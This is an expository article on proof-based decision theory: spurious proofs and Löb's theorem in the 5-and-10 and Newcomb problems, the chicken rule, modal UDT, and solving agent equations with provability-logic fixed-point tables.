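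3. U() then returns 5, so "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5" is true. "A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5" is true as well, because its antecedent is false. So X is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 by inspecting the programs, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, it proves X.

A proof of X therefore exists. Q() finds it, A() accepts it and takes action 1, and U() returns 5 instead of 10.

Nesov's comment on the post identifies two features that make Q() dangerous: Q() skips natural proofs, and the agent acts on whatever Q() returns. An easy natural proof shows from the text of U() that action 2 is best, because it yields 10 and not taking it yields at most 10. If Q() might stop at that proof, step 1 would fail, because a proof of X could exist without Q() returning it. Step 2 would fail if the agent might not act on the proof it received. Together, the two features ensure that if X is provable, it is true.

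The construction works for any action, however bad. Nesov writes that such a supplier "can argue you into doing anything at all". In Newcomb's problem, suppose the supplier looks only for a proof that two-boxing yields 1,000 and one-boxing yields no more. If such a proof exists, the agent two-boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

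### Harmful proofs without a malicious supplier

Q() is deliberately malicious, but Slepnev worries that a programmer could build a bad proof searcher by accident. Suppose U() performs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best is then longer because it has to follow that computation. The spurious proof for action 1 can skip the computation because it shows that this branch of the program never runs. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same searcher could choose the right action for a bad reason, and its success would not reveal the fault.

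Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about an agent without the built-in preference for 5. This agent takes the better action according to the first proof it finds about both actions. If it tries short proofs first, it takes 10 in the simple 5-and-10 problem. They expect this search order to fail when U() is harder to predict, because spurious proofs do not get much longer as the universe program becomes more complicated.

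The case against these ordinary searchers is weaker than the case against Q(). When a commenter asked whether someone could write a U() that forces a particular spurious proof on an agent that acts on the shortest suitable proof, Slepnev did not know. Another commenter made several attempts, and Slepnev's main objection was that such an agent might stop at a different proof before reaching the spurious one. It is then hard to prove in PA that the agent would act on the spurious sentence if it were provable, and the argument from Löb's theorem needs that step. In a later attempt, U() itself searched for the spurious proof and adjusted the payoffs, but its author conceded that the bad sentence was then provable whatever agent faced the problem.

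### Which valid proofs are safe to obey

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats the vulnerability as common to every agent that always obeys proofs about its own action and can reason formally about this habit. Such an agent is vulnerable whether an adversary presents the proof or the agent finds it alone.

A commenter on *pitfalls with proofs*, an introductory essay on the same idea, objected that a formal system is inconsistent if it can prove "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P. That is correct, but the argument needs this conditional only for a single sentence about the agent's action, and the agent's code makes the conditional provable in that case.

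Checking that an adviser's proofs are valid therefore does not make the adviser safe to obey. A valid proof of X guarantees that X is true, but the agent uses X to learn what it would get from the other action, and X is true only because the agent never takes that action. The adviser also chooses which provable sentence to present, and the agent's policy of obeying helps determine which sentences are provable.

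Some kinds of advice are safe from this trick. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein attributes the problem to the agent comparing the utilities of different actions. An agent with a fallback action that it abandons only for something provably better has the same weakness. If the fallback is taking the 10, the agent can prove that the fallback yields 1 and take the 5 instead, which makes the conditional about the fallback vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works similarly.

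Fallenstein contrasts these agents with a "satisficer", which takes an action only after finding a proof that the action achieves at least some fixed utility. If the threshold is 7, the satisficer needs a proof of A() = a → U() ≥ 7 before it takes action a. Taking a makes the antecedent true, so if PA is sound, the agent gets at least 7. In the 5-and-10 problem, no supplier of valid proofs can therefore make it take 5. But if the programmer sets the threshold at 4, "A() = 5 → U() ≥ 4" is a theorem, and an adviser who presents a proof of it can still get the agent to take 5.

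## Two repairs, the chicken rule and searching from the best outcome down

A satisficer is safe from the trick because it never compares actions, but an agent meant to find the best action must compare them. Two changes to the search make the comparison safe. One adds the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes that action. The other tests the possible outcomes in order, from the best down, without an explicit rule.

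### The agent with a halting oracle

The agent that Slepnev and Nesov described in 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, has three steps:

```
def A():
    for each action a:                        # step 1, the chicken rule
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:                        # step 2
        find a number u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is none: give up
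    return the a with the highest u found     # step 3
```

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes such an action and makes the theorem false. Nesov had stated the rule earlier that year for agents without an oracle. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the oracle was introduced mainly to remove the arbitrary limit on proof length.

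The agent uses the halting oracle only to check whether a search for a PA proof of some sentence would ever end. The searching program never calls the oracle, even if the sentence is about a program that does, such as A(). This matters because no halting oracle can correctly answer every question about programs that call it.

Two lemmas show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. These are the two genuine theorems, which follow from the text of U() alone.

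**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. By Lemma 1, A() = 1 would then imply two different values of U(), so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent take action 1, so PA would have proved something false, contradicting its soundness.

So if PA is sound, step 1 finds nothing, step 2 finds 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns 1.

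The rule also blocks the derivation that traps an agent in the 5-and-10 problem. That derivation needs PA to prove "if A() = 5 is provable, then A() = 5". With the chicken rule, a proof of A() = 5 would yield a proof of A() ≠ 10. Step 1 would then make the agent take 10, unless it had already found a proof of A() ≠ 5.

Since PA never proves A() ≠ a, adding A() = a to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory for each action a. One commenter on the post first welcomed this as a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, then played down its importance. Replacing the agent inside U() with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse would have the same effect, but anyone who can find every copy of the agent to replace already knows how U() depends on it.

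### Why the proof needs soundness

The post originally said that a proof of A() ≠ a would make PA inconsistent. Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the mistake. "Inconsistent" would be right for an agent with a length limit, because PA can verify the whole run and prove which action the agent takes. PA can't always verify a run that uses the oracle. It can confirm a "yes" by checking the proof, but a "no" means that some sentence has no proof, and PA never proves this about any sentence because it would imply PA's own consistency.

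Commenters on the post worked out how much each test in step 1 requires. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and the agent tests a first.

- If PA proved A() ≠ a, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore, from the agent's code, that A() = a. PA would be inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough to rule out a proof of A() ≠ a.
- If PA proved A() ≠ b, the agent would reach the test for b only after a "no" for a. PA alone can't prove that "no", but PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" can, by the previous point. The enlarged theory would prove A() = b as well as A() ≠ b, so it would be inconsistent. PA would then prove its own inconsistency.

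A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose the agent uses this theory, T, in place of PA. T proves that T proves everything, including A() ≠ a. Given the agent's code, T then proves that A() = a, and hence that A() ≠ b. Since T is in fact consistent, it does not prove A() ≠ a. The oracle therefore answers "no" for a and "yes" for b, and the agent takes b regardless of the two actions' payoffs. If b is two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the agent gets 1,000.

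PA cannot prove that the original agent one-boxes. If PA proved this, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and the agent would two-box. Proving that the agent one-boxes requires a stronger theory, such as standard set theory (ZFC), which proves that PA is sound. An agent that searched for proofs in ZFC would also one-box, but showing this would require assuming that ZFC is sound.

### Why the agent should not just ignore such actions

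The chicken rule looks perverse because it makes the agent take an action when there is a proof that it won't. A commenter suggested a milder rule, under which the agent ignores every action that PA proves it won't take and picks the best of the rest. Someone objected in reply that the agent would then do whatever PA proves it does, with no reason based on consequences.

The 5-and-10 problem shows how serious this objection is. The milder rule needs a default for the case where PA excludes both actions, and PA can't prove that this case never arises. Suppose the default is 5. If PA proved A() = 5, it would also prove A() ≠ 10, so the agent would ignore 10 and take 5, either as the only action left or as the default. PA can therefore prove from the agent's code that "if A() = 5 is provable, then A() = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5, and the agent takes 5. With 10 as the default, the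 same argument makes it take 10, so the default determines the action regardless of the payoffs.

### Predicting the action from the search order

Benson-Tilsen's agent, which stores the first provable utility on each action's list, has no explicit chicken rule. A theorem predicts what it does, on three assumptions:

- The agent has a halting oracle.
- The outcome depends only on the action. Any two agents that take the same action in U() get the same utility.
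- The universe is "transparent", which means that for each action, PA proves the conditional that gives its true utility.

Let u(a) be the true utility of action a, and f(a) the first number on the agent's list for a. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent stores either u(a) or f(a) for each action a, and that PA can prove this. The agent breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the actions. We say that one number beats another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and its action ranks higher.

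Action b dominates action a if u(b) and f(b) both beat f(a). Whichever of its two possible numbers the agent stores for b, it is then better than the first guess for a. Benson-Tilsen's theorem is equivalent to this statement:

**Theorem.** If PA is sound, the agent takes the action with the highest true utility among those that no other action dominates.

The proof has two parts.

1. *The agent never takes a dominated action.* Suppose b dominates a. If PA proved A() ≠ a, every utility would be provable for a, so the agent would store f(a). The number stored for b would beat f(a), so the agent would not take a. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if A() ≠ a is provable, then A() ≠ a". By Löb's theorem, it proves A() ≠ a.
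2. *The agent takes the best of the others.* Let m be the action taken, and suppose that another undominated action k has a true utility that beats u(m). PA is sound, so the agent stored u(m) for m. It did not store u(k) for k, since that would have beaten u(m). It therefore stored f(k), and u(m) beats f(k). Since m does not dominate k, f(k) must beat f(m). So u(k) beats u(m), u(m) beats f(k), and f(k) beats f(m), which means that k dominates m. By part 1, the agent would not have taken m.

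In the 5-and-10 problem, the true utilities are 5 and 10, and the theorem gives these results:

| First number tried for "take 5" | First number tried for "take 10" | Dominated action | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | take 10 | take 5 |
| 0 | 10 | take 5 | take 10 |
| 0 | 0 | the one that loses ties | the one that wins ties |
| 10 | 10 | take 5 if it loses ties, otherwise neither | take 10 |

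In the first row, both numbers that the agent could store for taking 5 are 5, which is more than the first guess of 0 for taking 10. Taking 5 therefore dominates taking 10, and the agent takes 5. In the last row, taking 5 doesn't dominate taking 10, because its true utility of 5 is less than 10, so the agent can take the 10.

A programmer who listed the utilities in ascending order would get the third row. The choice between 5 and 10 then depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule.

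### Why trying the best outcome first works

If every list begins with the highest possible utility, an action b can dominate a only if u(b) equals that maximum. The agent therefore always gets the best available result. If there is no highest utility, the programmer can put the symbol ∞ at the start of each list and treat it as larger than every number, so that no action dominates any other.

Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other search order guarantees the best result to a programmer who knows only the possible actions and outcomes. Suppose the lowest first guess is f(a), the guess for action a, and some outcome y is higher than f(a). If another action b yields y, then b dominates a, and the agent will never take a, even if a yields far more than y. The argument works only if something better than y is possible. If y is already the best possible outcome, the agent loses nothing by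 giving up a, so with a finite set of outcomes some other orders can also be safe.

Starting with the best outcome works because the search then includes an implicit chicken rule. The agent first checks whether PA proves that an action leads to the best possible outcome. PA may prove this because the action does lead there, or because PA proves that the agent will not take the action, which makes every conditional about taking it provable. In either case, the agent takes that action or another that passes the same test. If the first outcome checked is ∞, which no action achieves, only the second case is possible, and the test becomes the chicken rule.

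If the first entry is a utility that some action can achieve, a harmless spurious proof may remain. In the last row of the table, suppose the agent breaks ties in favor of taking 10. PA then proves A() ≠ 5, and the agent stores 10 as the utility of taking 5, but it still takes the 10 because of the tie-breaking rule.

Agents that don't use lists face the same difficulty. Suppose an agent always responds to a proof of A() ≠ a by taking some other action. PA can prove from the agent's code that if A() ≠ a is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() ≠ a, so the agent never takes a, however much utility a would yield. An agent that does well in every simple universe must therefore sometimes respond to such a proof by taking the action.

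Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides, applies the second repair to Newcomb's problem. The agent goes through the conceivable outcomes from best to worst, tries each action for each outcome, and stops at the first provable pair:

1. *One-boxing yields 1,001,000.* The text of U() implies that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, so PA could prove this only if it proved A() ≠ 1. The agent would then stop here and one-box, so PA would have proved something false.
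2. *Two-boxing yields 1,001,000.* PA could prove this only if it proved A() ≠ 2, but the agent would then stop here and two-box.
3. *One-boxing yields 1,000,000.* This follows from the text of U(), so the agent one-boxes.

This agent takes the action with the highest provable utility. Slepnev's 2010 agent did the same, using proofs up to length L. According to the slides, agents that search proofs up to a fixed size are "almost" equivalent to the version with no limit.

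### An agent without an oracle or a fixed limit

No computer has a halting oracle. In 2012 Slepnev proposed an ordinary program that uses the chicken rule and works out for itself how far to search. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* runs roughly like this:

```
def A():
    search the proofs, shortest first, until there is a theorem
        "A() = a → U() = u" for every action a
    L = the length of the longest of these proofs
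    search all proofs of length up to 10^L:
        if one proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a: return a
    return the a with the highest u found
```

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the first search ended with a spurious proof that taking 10 yields 0. L would probably be larger than the length of U()'s source code, since a proof has to state what it proves. A search up to length 10^L would then easily cover the genuine proof that taking 10 yields 10. Together, the two proofs give a short proof of A() ≠ 10, so the second search would make the agent take an action that PA proves it does not take. Because the run is finite, PA could also prove which action the agent takes, so PA would be inconsistent. Slepnev therefore assumes more than this agent needs by assuming soundness.

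The agent takes 10, and PA can prove A() ≠ 5 by following the run. That proof must be longer than 10^L, or the second search would have found it. According to one comment, the second search's real effect is to make the spurious proofs long, in addition to checking for short ones.

A reader asked why the second search had to go as far as 10^L instead of L + 1. One person replied that L + 1 should work in practice, but a larger bound makes it easier to prove things about the agent. Another answer was that with L + 1, two conflicting theorems about the same action might have proofs of nearly equal length, so it wouldn't be clear that the theorem with the shorter proof was the natural one, whereas 10^L makes the difference in length enormous.

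A variant from 2023 considers the actions one at a time. For each action a, it searches proofs in order of length until one gives a utility for a, but if it first finds a proof of A() ≠ a, it takes action a immediately. If PA is consistent, this rule ensures that every proof of A() ≠ a is longer than the first proof that gives a utility for a. A conditional that PA derives by first proving A() ≠ a therefore can't mislead the agent, which has already found a utility for a.

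These agents rely on genuine proofs being reasonably short. Slepnev acknowledges that the 2012 agent will fail if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one, though he had found no decision problem where this happens. A long computation placed before the better payoff, as in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, could make the genuine proof longer than 10^L, and the second search could then miss the conflict.

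The proof that the agent chooses well also depends on how the programmer writes U(), so it may fail for another program that returns the same value. Slepnev accepts this because two universe programs can return the same number without posing the same decision problem.

### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen does not find the rule wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. When the agent has an oracle, the rule does prevent it, and anyone else who reasons in PA, from proving which action the agent will take.

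But the loss is limited to PA. A stronger theory can still predict the agent, and if PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat. Benson-Tilsen's corollary also counts against a simpler solution, because the only search order that guarantees success contains the same rule. Benson-Tilsen takes this as "some small evidence" that the sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every consequence of their beliefs.

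The chicken rule applies only to proofs about the action itself, but this also protects the oracle agent from theorems about closely related facts. For example, PA might prove that a reliable predictor expects the agent to take 5, and that the predictor would expect 10 if the agent took 10. Taking 10 then implies a contradiction, so PA also proves A() ≠ 10, and the chicken rule applies to every proof of that sentence, however indirect. An agent with a limit on proof length is less secure, since it might find the two theorems but not the longer proof that combines them.

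Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could rewrite its own source code would delete the rule, and leaves the question open. The rule never applies if PA is sound, but PA can't prove that it never applies, since this would amount to proving its own consistency. Deleting the rule can still change what the agent does. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that stores the first utility it finds takes the 10 with the rule, but can end up with the 5 without it. Merging the rule into the search order leaves no separate clause to delete, but an agent that could rewrite its code could also reorder its lists.

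The rule is also hard to carry over to an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them. Such an agent evaluates an action by supposing that it takes that action, and the problem corresponding to spurious proofs is how to suppose something that has probability zero. A similar chicken rule would have the agent immediately take any action with probability zero, but Benson-Tilsen notes that in one formal framework for such probabilities, this may guarantee the action only an infinitesimal probability.

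## Computing what the agent does with provability logic

So far, each prediction about an agent has needed its own argument about which proofs exist. If the agent has finitely many actions and outcomes and no limit on proof length, a short calculation in provability logic can replace these arguments. Provability logic is a language just rich enough to express sentences such as "if PA proves that I take 5, then I take 5". The calculation can be done by hand, even for an agent with a halting oracle.

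### The logic of the box

Logicians usually call provability logic GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the usual connectives (∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬, → and ↔), the box, the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and the symbol ⊤ for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. GL has these axioms:

- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic, such as p → p
- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q)
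- □(□P → P) → □P

Two rules produce further theorems. If P and P → Q are theorems, then so is Q, and if P is a theorem, then so is □P.

The axiom about □(P → Q) is provability condition 2 from the proof of Löb's theorem, the rule that adds a box is condition 1, and the last axiom is Löb's theorem in the form that PA proves about itself. Condition 3, □P → □□P, needs no axiom because GL proves it. Let Q be P ∧ □P. Since □Q implies □P, P implies □Q → Q. Conditions 1 and 2 then give □P → □(□Q → Q), and Löb's axiom turns this into □P → □Q. Since □Q implies □□P, it follows that □P → □□P.

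To translate a formula of GL into arithmetic, one replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and reads the box as "PA proves". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if GL proves a formula, then PA proves every translation of it, and Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976. GL therefore captures everything that PA can prove about its own provability in this language. GL is also decidable, which means that a program can determine whether GL proves a given formula, though no program can do this for PA as a whole.

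*A primer on provability logic* points out that these results make it unnecessary to memorize the axioms, because showing that PA proves all translations of a formula also shows that GL proves the formula. The primer also mentions that if GL proves two formulas equivalent, either can replace the other anywhere, even inside a box. The calculations below use this rule constantly.

GL is decidable partly because it can express so little. It has no quantifiers, so it can't express "there is a proof of length at most L". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used GL for programs that reason about each other because direct proofs about such programs rely on delicate bounds on proof length. They call this a "bait-and-switch", but consider it justified because versions of the same tools exist for searches with a limit on proof length.

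### Modal UDT

Slepnev reformulated his oracle agent in GL. In Fallenstein's version, the resulting agent, modal UDT, follows this procedure:

```
def A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                return a
    return a default action
```

This is the search from the best outcome down, without a separate chicken rule. What GL adds is a way to write the whole procedure as a formula. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, does this for two actions and two outcomes. (The name is Slepnev's user name.) Let A be the sentence "the agent takes the first action on its list", so that ¬A means that it takes the second, and let O be the sentence "the better outcome occurs". With the second action as the default, the agent satisfies

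A ↔ □(A → O) ∨ (□(A → ¬O) ∧ ¬□(¬A → O)).

The agent takes the first action if PA proves that this action leads to the better outcome. Otherwise, it takes the first action only if PA proves that this action leads to the worse outcome but does not prove that the second action leads to the better one. With more actions and outcomes, each action has a formula stating that one of its tests succeeds and every earlier test fails.

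The modal method requires a finite number of outcomes. In the comments on the post, Demski considers an agent whose universe could be any program, so that infinitely many expected utilities are possible. He concludes that the modal method doesn't work for this agent and that it would have to search for a limited time.

### Why the agent mentions the universe only inside boxes

In the same comments, Fallenstein proposed general definitions. A modal decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, that use letters for the agent's actions to specify when that outcome occurs. A modal decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, that use letters for the outcomes to specify when the agent takes that action. GL must be able to prove that exactly one formula in each list holds.

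In the 5-and-10 problem, the outcome is 10 if the agent takes 10 and 5 if it takes 5. In Newcomb's problem, the outcome is 1,000,000 if the agent one-boxes and 1,000 if it two-boxes. The formulas for the outcomes 1,001,000 and 0 are ⊥, because the same letter represents both the predictor's call to A() and the agent's actual choice.

In a decision theory, every letter must be inside a box, because A() can only search for proofs about U(), and the box expresses provability. Logicians call a formula with this property fully modalized. A decision problem has no such restriction, because U() can run A().

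Without this restriction, the equations might have no solution or more than one. Suppose the better outcome occurs exactly when the agent acts, so that O ↔ A. If the agent acts exactly when the better outcome does not occur, then A ↔ ¬O, and hence A ↔ ¬A, which is impossible. If it instead acts exactly when the better outcome does occur, the equations reduce to A ↔ A, which holds whether or not it acts. Barasz and colleagues note the same problem in an earlier approach to games between programs, in which each strategy depends directly on the other player's output.

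If these agents search for proofs about O instead, their equations become A ↔ ¬□A and A ↔ □A. These are the equations of the Gödel and Henkin sentences, and each has exactly one solution.

### The fixed-point theorem

This follows from a general theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. In *The fixed point theorem*, Boolos (2010) calls it "the most striking application of modal logic" to the study of provability.

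**Fixed-point theorem.** Suppose every occurrence of the letter p in the formula φ(p) is inside a box. Then there is a formula H, without the letter p, such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H). Any two formulas with this property are provably equivalent.

H is called a fixed point because substituting it for p in φ(p) gives a formula equivalent to H. The only letters H can contain are those in φ(p) other than p. If p was the only letter, H consists only of ⊥, connectives and boxes, so it is a claim about PA that is either true or false.

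The theorem also covers several equations at once. *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an article on the online reference work Arbital, proves this by solving the equations one at a time. The proof finds a fixed point for the first letter, possibly still containing the other letters, then substitutes it into the remaining equations and continues until no letters are left.

To apply the theorem to an agent, we replace each outcome letter in the decision theory with the decision problem's formula for that outcome. The outcome letters are all inside boxes, so after the substitution every action letter is too, even if it was outside a box in the decision problem. The theorem then gives exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, so every modal decision theory has a definite action in every modal decision problem.

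This solution is a formula of GL, whereas the sentence "A() = 5" is a long statement about a particular program's code. Barasz and colleagues connect the two by showing that uniqueness also holds for sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences satisfy the same fully modalized equation, it also proves that they are equivalent. Two programmers who implement modal UDT in different languages, or code proofs as numbers in different ways, therefore get agents that take the same action. The order in which the agent tests actions can still matter, because it is part of the equation.

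### Working out the answer world by world

The fixed point can be found with a table. Its rows are "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each row contains the truth values of the relevant formulas at that world. Three rules fill in the table:

- At each world, the connectives ¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔ work as usual.
- □P is true at a world if P is true at every lower-numbered world.
- A letter has the same value at each world as the formula that defines it.

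World 0 has no worlds below it, so every formula that begins with a box is true there, even □⊥. These values determine the letters at world 0, which determine the boxes at world 1, and so on. Because every letter in the defining formula is inside a box, each step uses only values already computed, and there is only one solution.

For Gödel's sentence, G ↔ ¬□G, and Henkin's sentence, H ↔ □H, the table begins like this:

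| World | □G | G | □H | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |

H is true at every world, so its fixed point is ⊤. G is false at world 0 and true at all the others. The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, because every other world has a lower world. G is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means "PA is consistent".

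The table always stops changing after finitely many rows, and *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives a short proof. Once P is false at some world, □P is false at every higher one, so a formula that begins with a box can change its value only once, from true to false. A fully modalized formula combines finitely many of these, so it can change only finitely many times. One can stop as soon as two successive rows agree on every boxed formula, because all later rows will be the same.

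The truth value a sentence settles on is its actual truth value. The worlds represent different cases of what PA can prove, not different futures or actions the agent might take. In world 0, PA proves a contradiction, and so proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but proves □⊥, its own inconsistency. The sentence □…□⊥ with n boxes is true at exactly the worlds below n. If PA is sound, all these sentences are false, so reality lies beyond all the numbered worlds.

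Suppose a sentence S, built only from ⊥, connectives and boxes, is true at world n and every later world. Then the conditional "if □…□⊥ with n boxes is false, then S is true" holds at every world. GL proves every sentence of this kind that holds at all the numbered worlds, so PA proves the conditional. If PA is sound, the antecedent is true, and so S is true.

PA proves S if and only if S is true in every row of the table, including row 0. PA therefore proves Henkin's sentence but not Gödel's, although both are true.

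In the post, cousin_it begins with a simpler agent that acts exactly if PA proves that acting leads to a good outcome, so that A ↔ □(A → O). The table method gives the following results for four choices of O:

| The good outcome O occurs | Equation for A | Solution | In reality, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | A ↔ □(A → ⊤) | ⊤ | acts |
| never | A ↔ □(A → ⊥) | □⊥ | does not act |
| if the agent acts | A ↔ □(A → A) | ⊤ | acts |
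| if the agent does not act | A ↔ □(A → ¬A) | □⊥ | does not act |

The good outcome occurs in every case except the one where it is impossible. Arbital's *Modal combat* applies the same method to games between programs, and it also treats □⊥ as false when determining an action from a fixed point. Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their results about such games.

### The 5-and-10 problem with "take 5" first

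Let F be the sentence "the agent takes 5". With the lists that make it take the 5, Benson-Tilsen's agent takes 5 exactly if PA proves that taking 10 yields 0, and PA proves this exactly if it proves F. The agent's equation is therefore F ↔ □F, which is Henkin's equation again. So F is true at every world, and the agent fails by taking 5.

Modal UDT leads to a different equation. Suppose it tests taking 5 before taking 10. It starts with the outcome 10:

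1. *Does PA prove that taking 5 yields 10?* The agent gets 10 exactly if it does not take 5, so this conditional is F → ¬F, which is equivalent to ¬F. If PA proves ¬F, the agent takes 5.
2. *Does PA prove that taking 10 yields 10?* This conditional is ¬F → ¬F, a tautology. The agent takes 10 if it reaches this test.

The search never reaches the outcome 5. The agent takes 5 if and only if PA proves that it does not take 5, so F ↔ □¬F.

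| World | □¬F | F | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | take 5 |
| 1 | false | false | take 10 |
| 2 | false | false | take 10 |

At world 0, every test succeeds, so the agent takes the first action on its list. Since F is true there, □¬F is false at all higher worlds, and the agent takes 10 at each of them. F therefore has the same truth values as □⊥, and in reality the agent takes 10.

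We can check the result F ↔ □⊥ without the table. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including ¬F, so the agent takes 5. Conversely, suppose the agent takes 5. Then PA proves ¬F. By condition 3, PA also proves that it proves ¬F, so, by the agent's equation, PA proves F. PA therefore proves both F and ¬F, so it is inconsistent.

The table also shows why Löb's theorem does not force this agent to take 5. To apply the theorem, PA would have to prove □F → F. At world 1, □F is true because F is true at world 0, but F is false, so the conditional fails there and PA does not prove it.

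PA can't prove that the agent takes 10 either, because the agent takes 5 at world 0. If G stands for "the agent takes 10", the equation F ↔ □¬F becomes G ↔ ¬□G. So "the agent takes 10" is a Gödel sentence, and to prove it PA would have to prove its own consistency.

### The 5-and-10 problem with "take 10" first

Now suppose the agent tests taking 10 first. It checks whether PA proves that taking 10 yields 10. If T is the sentence "the agent takes 10", this conditional is T → T, so □(T → T) is true at every world. The agent's equation T ↔ □(T → T) therefore has the solution ⊤, and the agent takes 10 at every world, including world 0.

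This time PA proves that the agent takes 10. It therefore also proves that the agent doesn't take 5, and hence that taking 5 yields 10. This conditional is spurious but harmless, because the agent returns 10 before it would test the conditional.

Fallenstein used this case to correct cousin_it's post, which had said that its agent could not prove spurious conditionals. That agent collects all the provable conditionals before it chooses, so here it finds the spurious one too, though it still takes 10. According to Fallenstein's correction, the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals. The post now claims only that spurious conditionals never lead to a worse outcome than the agent could have had.

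The reason is the implicit chicken rule. If PA proves a spurious conditional about an action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. So some test for the best outcome succeeds, and if PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

The two search orders lead to the same action but differ in what PA can prove about it. At world 0 every test succeeds, so modal UDT always takes the first action on its list, and PA can never prove that it takes any other. An agent may therefore be able to prove what it will do if it tests the right action first, but not if it tests that action second.

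### Newcomb's problem and the theories that can predict the agent

The table for Newcomb's problem needs one more row before its values stop changing. Let B be the sentence "the agent one-boxes", and suppose the agent runs the same three tests as the agent in Slepnev's slides. It first tests whether one-boxing provably yields 1,001,000, then whether two-boxing does. Since that outcome never occurs, the two conditionals reduce to ¬B and B. The third test is whether one-boxing provably yields 1,000,000. This conditional reduces to the tautology B → B, so the test always succeeds. The agent one-boxes if the first test succeeds or the second fails, so B ↔ □¬B ∨ ¬□B.

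| World | □¬B | □B | B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | one-box |
| 1 | false | true | false | two-box |
| 2 | false | false | true | one-box |
| 3 | false | false | true | one-box |

The agent one-boxes in reality, but PA does not prove this because the statement is false at world 1. Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" rules out only world 0, so the resulting theory can't prove it either. Also adding the axiom "PA together with 'PA is consistent' is consistent" rules out worlds 0 and 1, and the theory then proves that the agent one-boxes. In the 5-and-10 problem with "take 5" first, the single axiom "PA is consistent" is enough to prove what the agent does, because the agent takes 10 from world 1 on.

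If the programmer removes 1,001,000 from the list of outcomes, the agent first looks for a proof that if it one-boxes, it gets 1,000,000. PA proves this conditional at every world, so the agent always one-boxes, and PA can prove that it does. Listing the impossible outcome 1,001,000 therefore doesn't change the agent's action here, but it prevents PA from proving which action the agent takes, just as an explicit chicken rule would.

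## Where the search finds the best action and where it cannot

Modal UDT got the best available outcome in both the 5-and-10 problem and Newcomb's problem. No decision theory can do that in every problem, because a universe program can check for one agent's source code and penalise that agent. A general theorem about modal UDT therefore needs a definition of a fair problem.

### A formal notion of fairness

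Informally, a problem is fair if it meets Benson-Tilsen's condition that the outcome depends only on the action. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a close relative of UDT, grants that no theory outperforms all others in every setting. It leaves open whether some theory matches or beats every other in fair problems, and notes that fairness still lacks a satisfactory formal definition.

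Fallenstein proposed a definition for problems written in provability logic. Let the letter a stand for "the agent takes the first action", and let P(a) be the formula for the better outcome. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

This means any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. With more than two actions or outcomes, a, b and P stand for lists of formulas, which must agree entry by entry.

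If the agent's letter never occurs inside a box, the condition is a tautology, so the problem is provably extensional. This is true of the 5-and-10 problem and of Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs A().

A problem can fail the condition if the letter occurs inside a □. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. An agent whose formula for one-boxing is ⊤ and an agent whose formula is ¬□⊥ ("PA is consistent") both one-box in reality, but PA proves this only about the first, so only the first gets the million. The rule for substituting equivalent formulas inside a □ requires PA to prove the equivalence, and PA does not prove that ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are equivalent.

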